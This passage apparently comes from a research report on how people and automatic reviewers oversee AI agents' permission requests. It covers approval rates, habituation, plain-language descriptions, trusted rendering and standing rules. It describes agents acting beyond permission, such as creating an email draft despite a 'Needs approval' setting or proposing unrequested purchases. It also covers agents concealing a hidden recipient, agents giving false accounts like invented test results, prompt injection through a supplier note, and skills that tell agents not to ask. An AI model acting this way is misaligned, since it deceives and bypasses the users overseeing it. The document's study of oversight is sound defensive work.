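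Agents may also follow instructions about permission that their users did not write. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs it, and people copy skills from one another. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million English-language skills. About one in 17 contained a line that loosened human oversight, such as an instruction to proceed without asking. Among the lines that used typical phrases about oversight, 13.3 percent loosened it and 36.4 percent tightened it. Of the loosening lines, 70.1 percent applied unconditionally. These counts don't show how often agents obey such lines or whether users have read them.

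### Do users believe that their words are binding?

The conversational form can lower perceived risk here only if users believe that a typed limit protects them more than it does. Yue apparently believed this. The memory experiment and the skill counts contain no evidence either way, and the survey's evidence is ambiguous.

In the survey, 50.5 percent of respondents said they set limits on an agent before it starts, for example through configuration or skills. That answer combines settings that software enforces with instructions that a model interprets, so it can't show whether people know the difference. One interviewee said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to", and 56.1 percent of survey respondents asked for more detailed ways to restrict what agents can do or access.

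These respondents work with software. Other people may be more likely to take a typed limit at face value because they have never seen a permission setting for an agent, but Salerno and colleagues did not survey them.

People can also misjudge what a button authorises. In Claude Code, choosing not to be asked again about a shell command saves a rule for future sessions, while the equivalent choice for editing files lasts only until the session ends. Someone could easily confuse the two without typing anything to the agent.

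Unlike a settings page, a chat lets users state limits that the software can't enforce. No settings page has a tick box for "don't delete anything important", so a user looking for one would discover that the protection doesn't exist. In a chat, the user can type those words, and the model will probably reply that it understands. A more useful reply would come from the harness, which could check its own rules and report that no setting currently prevents the agent from deleting files.

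## How carefully do users check what an agent asks to do?

An agent can lose or misread a limit the user typed, so for many users the approval prompt is the last chance to stop an unwanted deletion. Companies that make agents can count how often users click yes, but that count doesn't show whether users read the command.

### Why a 97 percent approval rate proves little

The 97 percent approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is slightly above the 93 percent Anthropic had reported earlier. Users of the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1 percent of requests during a sample week, according to Giri and Raina (2026) in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*.

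These rates cover only the decisions that still reached a person. Kiro asked for approval before 15.8 percent of tool calls, and 13.4 percent of its sessions began with approvals turned off. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start without approval prompts, and by June 2026 almost half of the active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. People who find the prompts tiresome can thus drop out of the statistics, so the remaining users probably look more careful than users as a whole.

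Even among people who see the prompts, a high approval rate is compatible with almost any level of care. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous, and four hypothetical users each answer 10,000 requests.

| Invented user | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the dangerous ones | 100 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 99% |
| Also refuses 200 harmless ones | 100 of 100 | 200 of 9,900 | 97% |
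| Refuses 3 percent at random, unread | 3 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 100% |

The perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of requests, more than real users do. Two of the other users each approve 97 percent, but one stops every dangerous request and the other stops three.

Automatic reviewers, which don't get bored, approve actions at similar rates. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a model that can answer permission requests in place of Codex's users. In the paper's illustration of its use inside OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, and the model approved all but 7 of them. But it denied 90.3 percent of the actions in a test set that OpenAI had built to show agents going too far. Of the actions it checked, Kiro's automatic reviewer handled roughly 97 percent without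 asking the user and blocked under 1 percent. The reviewer in Cursor, another coding tool, blocks about 4 percent, according to *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak).

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

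Anthropic also gave the same commands to Claude Code's automatic reviewer. The table combines the two sets of decisions. Anthropic published the totals for blocked commands and the counts of 800 and 6, and the rest follow by subtraction.

| | Automatic review blocked it | Automatic review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
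| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while the automatic reviewer stopped 89 percent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed.

About 17 percent of testers caught the dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. The comparison is fair if the command's timing was random. Otherwise, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. It is unclear from Anthropic's article whether the timing was random.

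It also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so there is no baseline for the 86 percent approval rate for unsafe ones. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse about 3 percent of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, their 17 percent refusal rate for unsafe commands early in a session would mean that some of them had noticed something wrong. The 5 percent rate at the end would be little better than refusing at random.

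Developers working on their own code might well catch more than 13.6 percent, because the testers had a paid task to finish and a wrong click could not damage their own work. Laboratory participants have also overridden browser warnings more often than people do in normal browsing.

Other features of the experiment should have made the testers more alert than usual. They knew someone was watching their work, and the command was blatant. The command also presumably didn't fit what the agent had been doing, because only the prompt's text had changed. Users may not have that clue when an agent makes a real mistake.

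It is less clear how well the testers could read commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but paid developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces. Someone who doesn't know what `rm -rf` does might approve it as readily as `npm test`.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was promoting automatic review and sells the models that do the reviewing. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they favored the automatic reviewer. On a harder test of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, the reviewer missed 17 percent. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching from careful manual approval to the automatic reviewer was "arguably a regression".

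This gives more reason to doubt the 89 percent catch rate for automatic review than the 13.6 percent for human testers. Willison points out that automatic review still let 11 percent of the commands through, but readily accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour. Even if real users caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still approve about 59 percent of them.

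Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Flagged sessions also aren't typical of either group.

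### A game in which threats were common

Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, collected far more decisions, but under much less realistic conditions. Players of a browser game approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure, making 409,000 decisions in over 40,000 runs. The average player missed about a third of the threats, while Anthropic's testers missed 86 percent.

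| Kind of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running foreign code | Installing a package with a deceptively similar name | 33.4% |
| Reading outside the task | Displaying a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

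The players knew that they were looking for threats, and about 34 percent of the commands were threats. In ordinary work the proportion is tiny, and rarity alone makes people miss more threats. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching for a target missed it 7 percent of the time when it was present in 50 percent of trials, and 30 percent of the time when it was present in 1 percent. Psychologists have found the same effect with baggage scans and mammograms. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets turn up well under 1 percent of the time in real cancer and baggage screening.

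*A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) reports a similar experiment with email. After some training, 30 students sorted 300 messages, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were suspicious. The survey concludes that users get worse at detecting attacks as automatic filters remove more of them. If so, making an agent safer would make its users worse at catching the dangerous requests that remain, even if they saw no more prompts than before.

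The game also recorded how often players blocked safe commands, which Anthropic's experiment did not. Of all players, 35.2 percent caught every threat, but only 20.8 percent did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Some of the others who caught every threat had blocked every command. Another 7 percent of players approved every command.

Many players seem to have judged commands by how alarming they looked. They blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45 percent of the time, although it only deletes generated files that the next build will recreate. They approved `npm run analyze` 64.7 percent of the time, making it the most-missed threat in the game. That command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", which in this case sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script in the agent's history just above the prompt, so players could have seen what it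 did without opening a file.

Players missed this command and two similar ones, `npm run setup` and `npm run deploy`, 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent for other attacks that sent data out or ran foreign code. Wauters concludes that people may not read the history closely. Time pressure may be part of the reason, since players lost time if they stopped to read the history.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

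*From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that developers' habit of reading code before they accept it mostly doesn't carry over to an agent's requests. In its survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026, 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review.

The figure includes anyone who is lax about even one type of action, so it sounds worse than it is. The share for individual types ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected services. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible, and the researchers treat it as a habit rather than a mistake.

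Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67 percent did, and the difference could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

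Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve some type of action without close review. Seventy percent of them did so, compared with 43 percent of those who had not heard of one. Heavy users probably hear about more problems and face more approval prompts, but the association remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers may be watching the agent's output instead of studying each request, though the survey can't confirm this.

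In the interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 percent of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all alike and "stopped caring".

Records of code review show a similar drift in behaviour. *Habituation at the Gate* reports that reviewers' approval rate for agent-written changes rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent. Only 52 percent of the reviewers became more approving, while 28 percent became less so and the rest did not change.

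The paper's main argument for habituation is that the reviewers whose approval rate rose most also cut their comments most, while those with a steady approval rate wrote about as many comments as before. But better code would produce the same pattern, and all four main agents in the study received updates during 2025. The median time between a change's arrival and its review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests that a growing workload may have contributed.

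Even at the end, these reviewers approved far less often than people who answer permission prompts. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a code review can end in a comment without a verdict. Still, code reviewers can see the change and return to it later, whereas an approval prompt interrupts someone who is waiting for the work to continue.

People who do check may not know how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made an automatic test fail, but they often missed faults that the tests didn't catch, and remained highly confident. Deleting the wrong folder is a similarly hidden fault, because the command succeeds and the agent reports that it has freed disk space.

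### Why people turn down plans

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of permission requests. Ronacher (2025) examined the software and found that a plan is a text file with no structure beyond its prose, so the difference is evidence against any simple claim that plain language makes people less careful.

But a user who rejects a plan may only be asking for changes. *Claude Code Planning Mode Posture Is Off Balance* quotes a version of the dialog in which the only way to refuse is "No, keep planning". Anthropic describes approving a plan as a design review, done while changing course still only means editing a document. Its sample plan lists the files to change, the order of work, a technical risk and the tests that will show whether the work succeeded.

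Developers' reasons for intervening while an agent works fit this interpretation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65 percent of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 54 percent because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 percent said it was because the agent was about to run a risky command.

Plans also differ from commands in ways unrelated to language. Users typically see a plan before any work has begun, so sending it back causes little delay, while refusing a command holds up a task already under way. Users also have fewer plans than commands to read, and because they know what they want done, they can judge a plan without knowing any shell commands. Claude Code's permission prompts usually include a short description in ordinary language, so comparing plans with commands does not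 fully separate prose from code.

The `npm run` results from the game give some support to the opposite view. "Run analyze" is almost plain English and sounds harmless, while `rm -rf dist/` looks frightening even though it is harmless. Players may have been reassured by the wording, but they may equally have recognised a type of command that they run every day. The game's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

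A better test would show some users a plan and others a permission prompt, both containing the same dangerous step, such as deleting a folder of original photographs. If users caught the step more often in the plan, the high rejection rate for plans would reflect some alertness to danger. But users might send the plan back to change the file names and leave the deletion in, which would suggest that they reject plans for other reasons.

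### Habituation, unreadable commands and earned trust

Habituation should make people miss more as the prompts accumulate. In Anthropic's experiment, detection fell by 12 points during the session, so repetition within the session can explain at most that much of what testers missed. The testers may also have had older habits from years of clicking through other dialogs, in which case habituation caused more of the misses than the experiment can show.

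The game gives weaker evidence of decline. Players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end, whether they had answered many commands or few. Ten commands are hardly enough to habituate players, and Wauters suggests they may have rushed as time ran out.

If users make mistakes because they can't read the commands, the mistakes should start at the first prompt, and some commands should fool people much more often than others. The game's results fit this explanation well, since obviously destructive commands fooled about one player in nine and a familiar script name fooled almost two in three. The explanation fits Anthropic's result less well, because the commands there were clearly dangerous, at least to someone who can read a shell command.

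In one set of reports of actual damage, far more users had turned off approval prompts than had misread them. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt had not made clear what would happen to the files. Some reports involved both.

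The most favourable explanation is earned trust, since someone who has watched an agent work well for months has a reason to check less. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let everything run without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

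Interrupting an agent as it works may be a good way to supervise most tasks. When Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made through its public programming interface, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. But an interruption can't undo a command that has already deleted files, and users mostly interrupted for the same sorts of reasons that they reject plans. The most common reason was that the agent needed missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent).

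Users can also come to trust an agent more than their experience with it justifies. If one request in 100 is dangerous, the chance that 50 requests in a row are all harmless is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. Most users would therefore see nothing go wrong in their first 50 prompts, but they would be wrong to conclude that the agent never makes dangerous requests. Those prompts may also have been mostly requests to run tests, from which a user can learn very little about the risk of the first request to delete a folder.

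## Is a plain-language description easier to judge than the command itself?

Someone who doesn't know what `rm -rf` does gains little from an approval prompt that shows it. A plain-language description would be easier to read, but it might come from the agent asking for permission, and it might leave out the detail that makes the action dangerous.

Products differ in what they show users when asking for approval. According to Wang and colleagues, the default prompt in Manus, a general-purpose agent, asks whether to allow an action and gives no context. Many coding agents display the raw command. Others add a note about the risk, preview file changes, or show an expandable summary. The most informative displays usually accompany file edits and plans. For a single command, the most common kind of request, the user often sees one line of raw text.

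Many users look at only part of a request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8 percent said they checked the file named in a request, and 25.2 percent said they focused on the command or the title. Users who read only the title rely on its writer to describe the request accurately.

### One request in three forms

Suppose the agent on the full laptop finds old zip archives that the user has already unpacked, and asks to delete them. The request could appear in any of these forms.

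| Form | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Raw command | `find ~/Downloads -name "*.zip" -mtime +180 -delete` |
| Agent's summary | "Clean up old archives" |
| Statement of the consequence | "Permanently deletes 14 zip files (6.2 GB) from Downloads. An unpacked copy of each is in the same folder." |

The request is harmless because the user keeps the contents of every archive, but the command may alarm someone who recognises only the word "delete". A person who can read the command knows that it deletes every zip file in Downloads or its subfolders that has been unchanged for more than 180 days. Even that person can't tell from the command whether it will delete 14 files or 1,400, or whether copies exist.

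Anyone can read a summary such as "clean up old files", but "clean up" might mean moving files to the Bin, and "old" might mean from last month. The same summary could also describe a command that deletes the only copy of a family's photographs.

The statement of the consequence gives the facts the user needs, but something has to establish them first. Ordinary software can count the files and add up their sizes. Checking that each unpacked copy is complete takes more work. If the model only guesses from the file names that the copies are complete, the statement looks more precise than the summary but is no more reliable.

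### When an expert could not judge the command either

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two software projects in which an agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`, which is supposed to delete generated files and rebuild the program. The `make` tool follows instructions stored in a separate file in each project. In one project those instructions delete only the generated files, but in the other they delete the source code and its history. A user who saw only the command could not tell which would happen, however skilled they were at reading commands.

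Wu and colleagues built a system that runs each command in an isolated environment, records what it does, and holds back the result until a language model has approved it. If the model rejects the result, the system restores the earlier state. They tested it on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command started a tool that destroyed files. Harm occurred in 7.8 percent of the tasks with their system and in at least 35.3 percent with each of six existing systems. Their system blocked only 1.0 percent of matching tasks in which the same command was safe. Giving the model predicted effects instead of recorded ones also reduced harm but did not reduce how often safe commands were blocked.

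The approvers in these tests were language models, so the results don't show how well people would use such a record. They do show that even an exact command may leave out facts needed for a good decision. A trial run can't reveal everything either. The system can restore a deleted file but can't recall a sent email, so it blocks outside connections during the trial and reports any attempt to make one.

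### Four versions of the same request

The best evidence from people comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the detailed invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would break the user's rule.

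Each participant answered six harmful and six harmless requests on one of four screens:

- The basic screen had a short description of the action.
- The detailed screen added the exact values in the tool call, such as the file and the recipient.
- The log screen added the user's original instruction and a complete list of the agent's earlier steps, in order of time.
- The consequence screen presented the same facts as the log screen but combined the relevant ones in a statement above the buttons, with links to the steps that supported it.

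In the invoice example, the statement began, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It didn't say whether this broke the rule.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Detailed | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
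| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The gap between approval rates for harmless and harmful requests grew from 37 percentage points on the basic screen to 62 on the consequence screen. People who saw more information were therefore better at telling the two apart, not just more likely to refuse everything.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Participants approved 66 of 120 harmful requests on the basic screen, 39 on the log screen and 29 on the consequence screen. The log and consequence screens contained the same facts, so any difference between them beyond chance must come from how they organised those facts. After statistical adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower on the consequence screen than on the log screen, but the 95 percent credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so organisation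 may have made no difference. Participants answered about five seconds faster on the consequence screen, and the interval for that difference narrowly excluded zero.

Neither the basic nor the detailed screen repeated the user's restriction or showed where the attachment came from, so nobody could have recognised the problem with `report.csv` from the screen alone. The 55 percent figure for the basic screen therefore doesn't mean that over half the participants were careless. Real users would have the advantage of having written the restriction themselves, but they still wouldn't know what the agent had put in the file.

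Organising the facts did not help with every kind of problem. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests on both the log and the consequence screens. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too short to explain such a chain.

Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, far more than an agent's user would normally see. Only 20 people used each screen, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. The fuller screens also took more effort. At the median times, 100 requests would take about 27 minutes on the basic screen and 55 minutes on the consequence screen. People who faced that many might stop reading, and the advantage could disappear.

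The experiment also doesn't compare plain language with shell commands, because the exact details were things like files and recipients. The results support telling users more about an action, but they can't show how much a plain-language description would help someone judge a command like `rm -rf`.

Participants saw only correct consequence statements. In real use, software would have to generate them, and Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring program separately on 120 harmful cases. It flagged 107, reported insufficient evidence for six, and missed seven. They warn that a confident but wrong statement could cause the over-reliance it is meant to prevent, and recommend an experiment in which some statements are deliberately wrong.

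### Who should write the description?

The monitoring program in that study records the agent's tool calls and never reads the agent's account of them. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that all approval prompts should follow this principle, which they call trusted rendering. Under trusted rendering, the system that enforces the decision writes the description, not the agent requesting permission.

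Their argument starts from online payments. European rules require that customers see the amount and payee when they approve a remote payment, and that the approval apply only to that amount and payee. If a shop could write whatever it liked on the bank's approval screen, the customer's consent would mean little. An agent that writes its own permission request creates a similar problem, because the user approves a description but the software runs a tool call, and the two may not match.

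In the proposed design, a separate program receives the tool call, builds the approval card from it and, if the user agrees, runs that call and no other. The card lists every recipient, account or file that the call names. It can also include the agent's explanation, in a box labeled as possibly false.

Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to approve or refuse an agent's request to email a report to the user's boss. The agent had added a second, hidden recipient and left this out of its description. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the description, and all 15 refused it when they saw the card. Across 23 harmful requests, the models refused 30 percent with the description and 98 percent with the card. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests with the card and none with the description. Most of the harmless requests were refused because the card displayed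 placeholder text that the researchers had put in the invented emails.

No people took part in these tests. The approvers were either language models or programs that followed fixed scripts, and the scripted programs' results depend on what the researchers assumed about human behaviour. In one set of tests, the agent gave a false account of what it was doing.

| Scripted approver | What it saw | Harmful requests that succeeded |
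|---|---|---|
| Compared the request with the task | Agent's description | 54% |
| Compared the request with the task | Card, including the agent's explanation | 3% |
| Believed any explanation on the screen | Card, including the agent's explanation | 54% |
| Believed any explanation on the screen | Card without the explanation | 5% |

A trustworthy card doesn't help someone who reads only the agent's explanation. The language models seemed to rely on the card, since removing the explanation hardly changed their decisions, but people may behave differently. Many iPhone users thought Apple had written reasons that came from app developers, so people might also miss a label saying that the agent wrote the explanation.

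Kodathala and colleagues assume an attacker controls the agent, but trusted rendering may also be useful when nobody has tampered with the agent. If the model wrongly infers that `old-exports` contains spare copies, it may propose deleting the folder and describe the action as "Remove old export files". The description matches the command because both come from the same mistake. A file count from the harness would not depend on that inference and might alert the user to the error.

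Agents sometimes give false accounts in ordinary use as well. Among the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues that recorded how the agent reacted after doing harm, 11 percent described a false account, such as invented test results. The agents gave these accounts after the damage, so the figure doesn't show how often the description in an approval prompt is misleading.

A reliable author can still write an incomplete description. The card is based on the tool call, so `make clean && make` would produce much the same card in both projects Wu and colleagues describe. To warn the user about the lost source code, the system would also have to examine the project's files or try out the command.

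Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software packages for building or running agents and found that most provide no trusted card and leave the developer to decide what the user sees. The main exception was OpenClaw, whose card reveals invisible characters and limits the length of the text. The researchers were also able to test whether an action could change after the user had approved it in eight approval mechanisms. In four of them it could, and in that case even a perfect description doesn't protect the user.

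According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), users can press Ctrl+E at some Claude Code prompts to see an explanation of the command and its risk without running it. The explanation may help people who can't read shell commands, but they have to suspect that they need it, and Chrome users rarely opened the equivalent link on security warnings.

### Clearer displays and misplaced confidence

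A description can make people feel better informed without improving their decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, who checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In the second and third studies, participants judged answers after the agent had finished rather than approving actions beforehand.

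The first study used the agent's normal display, a long log of steps and summaries with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study tested shorter displays. Participants recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent with a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, because a sensible plan had reassured them about steps that the agent carried out badly.

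In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary display with a new one that combined the checklist with the full log and linked each item to its evidence. The new display apparently helped people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the ordinary one, a negligible difference. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each.

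Participants also rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7.

| Judgement | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the ordinary display, people who accepted a wrong answer were much less confident than those who accepted a right one, and their doubts could have prompted them to look again. With the new display, people were about equally confident whether the answer they accepted was right or wrong. The average confidence in accepted wrong answers comes from only 11 judgements per display, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

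The checklist's green ticks may have contributed. Researchers prepared the checklist by hand, but they ticked every requirement the agent had logged as met, even when the log was wrong. The checklist presented the agent's claims more clearly but didn't correct them. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where the facts came from an independent record and were always correct, confidence matched accuracy slightly better on the consequence screen than on the log screen. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the source of the facts made the difference.

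In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming tasks, too, people's confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding faults varied widely.

### Watching an agent on a manipulative website

An agent's account can also narrow what people look at. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, gave 22 people tasks on 16 invented websites. Each site contained one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the visitor's data. Participants did eight tasks themselves. For the other eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, with its text plan shown beside the website. They could approve the agent's actions by letting the recording play, or skip the task if they disagreed.

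According to the published rates, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising the agent in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two, although the paper's text counts 14 improvements. Some of the benefit probably came from the agent itself. When Tang and colleagues had tested Operator alone, it avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. On each of those 11 sites, at least 90 percent of the people supervising it avoided the manipulation. On the other five, the rates ranged from 25 to 82 percent, and four of these were still higher than the rates for people working by themselves.

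Participants noticed less of what was on the page when they supervised the agent. They reported no awareness of manipulation in 66 percent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of those they did alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons. Participants often protected themselves by skipping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as ignoring the terms and conditions. Skipping a task has no consequences in an experiment, but someone who needs the task done may be less willing to stop.

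Tang and colleagues conclude that a confirmation without evidence becomes a "blind approval", and they want agents to show what they inspected and which options they considered. For `old-exports`, the agent would have to say that it never opened the folder.

### Readability, completeness or source?

Completeness has the strongest support from experiments with people. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, there were 37 fewer harmful approvals with the consequence screen than with the basic screen, and adding facts accounted for 27 of them. The facts that helped were about the action's history and the user's own restriction, and a raw command contains neither.

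People can't use facts they don't understand, so a description has to be readable, but readability can do harm when the content is wrong or incomplete. The clearer display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues seems to have removed justified doubts. A description like "Clean up old archives" could also reassure a user who would have hesitated over an unfamiliar command.

Who writes the description matters most when the agent has made a mistake or someone has manipulated it, which are the cases an approval prompt exists to catch. The argument for having the system write the description instead of the agent is strong, but nobody appears to have tested whether people then catch more harmful requests. A test would need to give one group prompts written by the agent and another group equally readable prompts written by the system, and include some requests that the agent described wrongly.

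These experiments suggest that ordinary language doesn't necessarily make people careless, though none of them measured how dangerous people thought an action was. The consequence screen explained the danger in ordinary sentences, and its users approved the fewest harmful requests. They also took twice as long to answer it as the basic screen, so it would be impractical to show it for every file an agent reads. A short line may be enough for a routine test, but before a permanent deletion the user needs to know which files will be deleted, whether a copy exists, and what the agent has not checked.

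## Do standing rules or automatic review protect people better than asking each time?

Even the clearest approval prompt protects only users who read it. Developers have two main ways to ask less often. They can let users set standing rules for whole classes of actions, or have a second model review each tool call in the user's place.

| Design | Who judges the risk | When | What they have to go on |
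|---|---|---|---|
| Asking each time | The user | When the agent proposes an action | The particular action, if the prompt describes it well |
| Standing rules | The user | Before the work begins | Only the kind of action |
| Automatic review | A model | When the agent proposes an action | The particular action and the user's request, but not what the user left unsaid |

A standing rule can be set to "allow", "ask" or "never". An "ask" rule still leaves the user to decide at each prompt.

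Products can combine standing rules with automatic review. Kiro applies the user's rules first and sends any action they don't cover to a model for review. Giri and Raina report that during a week of use inside Amazon, rules handled about 70 percent of actions and the model reviewed the rest.

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals. Six let users write permissions in ordinary sentences, and five ask for no permissions and infer them from the user's request or the situation. They looked for three qualities: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. Every proposal had at least one of these, but none had all three. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

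They also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and a reviewer they could barely see or control. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked before every action that needed permission. In agent mode, where it operated a remote browser, it offered no permission settings and could open Gmail without asking.

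With its "Needs approval" setting on, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. Michael and Roesner warn that frequent prompts can make users think they have more control than they do. Someone who has chosen "Needs approval" could reasonably believe that nothing happens without their consent, and would underestimate the risk no matter how the agent talked.

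### A simulated day with seven unrequested actions

Yan compared the three designs in an experiment with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and wrapping up travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant offered to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read the user's private messages.

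One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. A second group had automatic review, in which a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user. The third group began by setting a rule of "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

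| | Asking each time | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time on rules and prompts | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People with standing rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked each time, and 14.5 points less than people with automatic review. Only the difference between standing rules and asking each time remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions, so asking each time and automatic review did not block more overreach simply by refusing everything.

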